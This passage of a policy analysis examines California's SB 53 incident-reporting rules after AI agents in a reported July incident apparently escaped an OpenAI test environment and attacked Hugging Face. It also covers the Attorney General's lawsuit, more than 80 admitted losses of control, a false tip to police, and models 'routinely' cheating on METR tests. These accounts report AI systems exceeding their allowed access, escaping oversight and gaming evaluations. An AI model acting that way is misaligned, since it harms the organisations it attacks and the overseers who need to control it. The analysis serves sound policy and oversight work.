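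*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after July, companies quickly identified similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may never face a deadline.

### The Attorney General's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation by early September. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

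The California Attorney General's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misleading the public about its precautions. Its title cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Under those general laws, Bonta does not have to show that the attack fits one of the four categories of critical safety incident.

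The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from this complaint, which says OpenAI recently admitted it to the Attorney General's Office. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. If that is accurate, even a formal demand from the Attorney General produced a total but little detail.

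OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and objects that the suit singles out OpenAI over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support this last point, although other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI's. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested the allegations.

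Cal OES was applying a narrow definition and Bonta is relying on broad laws, so the two state offices do not formally contradict each other. But California has now sued a company over an event that, in the view of Cal OES, the state's incident-reporting law did not require the company to report.

### What a missing report means

One of the four predictions drawn from earlier disclosure rules was that incident reports would be rare and that outsiders would be unable to tell what the lack of reports meant. It is too early to test whether reports are rare. The summary due in 2027 may show how many reports Cal OES reviewed, if the office includes a count.

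In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers as companies that had revealed no containment failures, and warned that this did not mean they had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Until then, outsiders could not tell from its silence whether it had anything to report.

A simple calculation shows how little a missing report can tell the state under the present definition. Suppose that officials think there is an even chance that a certain developer has lost control of a model during testing this year. If the law does not cover such events, the developer files nothing whether or not one happened, so officials should still put the chance at 50 percent. If the law covered these events and developers reported 80 percent of them, silence would reduce the chance to:

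(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent

A broader definition would help much less if developers missed many of their own incidents. If they detected and reported only 30 percent, silence would still leave a chance of about 41 percent. These rates are invented, but poor detection is a realistic concern, since Hugging Face had to alert OpenAI to the July attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that witnesses, including evaluation groups such as METR, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

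The record also broadly supports the prediction that outsiders would find problems before the regulator. Hugging Face detected the July attack, and Reuters reported the German case before any California agency had mentioned it. The companies found many other incidents themselves once they began to look. Bonta's figure of 80 is the clearest exception, because a state office obtained it and made it public.

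### What a wider rule would cost

The simplest objection to a wider rule is that a small office would receive more reports than it could handle. How serious this would be depends on what counts as an incident. If five developers each had 80 losses of control a year, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, fewer than two per working day. If the law covered every unauthorised act by a test model, the number could run into the thousands. METR has found that AI models "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tests, and a report on each attempt would make the few important reports hard to find.

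Developers might also test less. OpenAI switched off its models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability accurately. If every surprise in such a test led to a report, and perhaps a lawsuit, companies would have a reason to run easier tests or look less closely at the results. Arnold and Llerena identify a related danger in rules that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law sets minimum standards for the assessment, the company can avoid reporting by assessing less.

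The companies that disclose the most may also attract the most scrutiny. OpenAI described the July attack publicly, and its home state sued it four months later. The suit concerns its safeguards and public statements, not its decision to disclose, but another developer's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to disclose. California has no equivalent of the protection that NASA's scheme gives pilots. Matias and Zhang write that New York's law also gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file, with strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest.

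Detailed reports could reveal trade secrets or describe a weakness that an attacker could use before anyone fixes it. California's confidentiality rules already address much of this risk, but they also prevent outsiders from learning from the reports. Arnold and Llerena considered public discussion of the Hugging Face attack invaluable, including questions from employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

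They suggest ways to limit these costs. Companies could report most events periodically and give rapid notice only of the most severe. A company still dealing with an emergency could file a brief notice and send the details later. Governments could let companies combine and anonymise reports of less serious events. An agency with limited rulemaking power could adjust the list of reportable events as regulators learned which ones mattered. These measures would answer the flooding objection fairly well, but none would remove a company's fear that its report might be used as evidence against it.

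### Competing repairs

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

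This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Australian case. It would miss the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which did not involve breaking any security control. It would also miss an agent that took over OpenAI's internal systems without touching anyone else's, although such an agent might be just as dangerous. The monitoring duty would address the detection problem, but the state would learn nothing from it unless developers also had to report what they found.

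Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, argues that the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the safeguards may be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. The objection is weaker while SB 53 covers only the largest models, which few small companies can afford to train.

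New York will require reports within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows, and will exempt them from the state's freedom-of-information law. Its definition of an incident is the same as California's, so its office would receive faster reports of the same narrow set of events. New York can still improve on California by using its power to write rules and request further information. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a short initial report would not answer, such as how hard it was for the agents to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar events before.

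*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states with few technical staff, but only after a developer had filed a report.

The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Code of Practice, the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They must then send updates until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report afterwards. An attack like the one in July would probably qualify,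 although a developer could argue that the rules do not cover a model it has never released. The AI Office can share information with other countries that sign a confidentiality agreement, so American officials might learn of a Californian company's incident from the AI Office.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would it cover the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Injury or catastrophe, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No, according to Cal OES |
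| New York, from January 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours | Doubtful, for the same reasons |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for the first report | Probably |
| OpenAI's request | Conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its data | None reported | Yes, if reporting accompanies monitoring |
| Arnold and Llerena | Unexpected events, signs of dangerous abilities, failures of safety or security | Quick notice for the worst, periodic reports for the rest | Yes |

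### Employees as a source

Employees could reveal an incident that their company had decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who take certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it.

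The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed strange activity on a server might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

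A covered employee's complaint must also rest on reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. If the law did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, an employee could not have complained that its silence broke the law, and would have had to argue that the attack revealed a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower channel therefore has much the same gap as the reporting rule. California's general employment law protects a wider range of workers who report suspected crimes, and hacking another company may well be a crime, but an employee would need good legal advice before relying on that law.

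### Changes still to come

Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Newsom's September order on safety audits also gave state agencies until 16 November to submit recommendations on expanded incident reporting and kill switches. On 18 November, his office announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

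Changing the definition through legislation would be slow. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent or the state uses another route, such as the budget. A new definition passed the ordinary way in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028, and the current one would still cover incidents in 2027.
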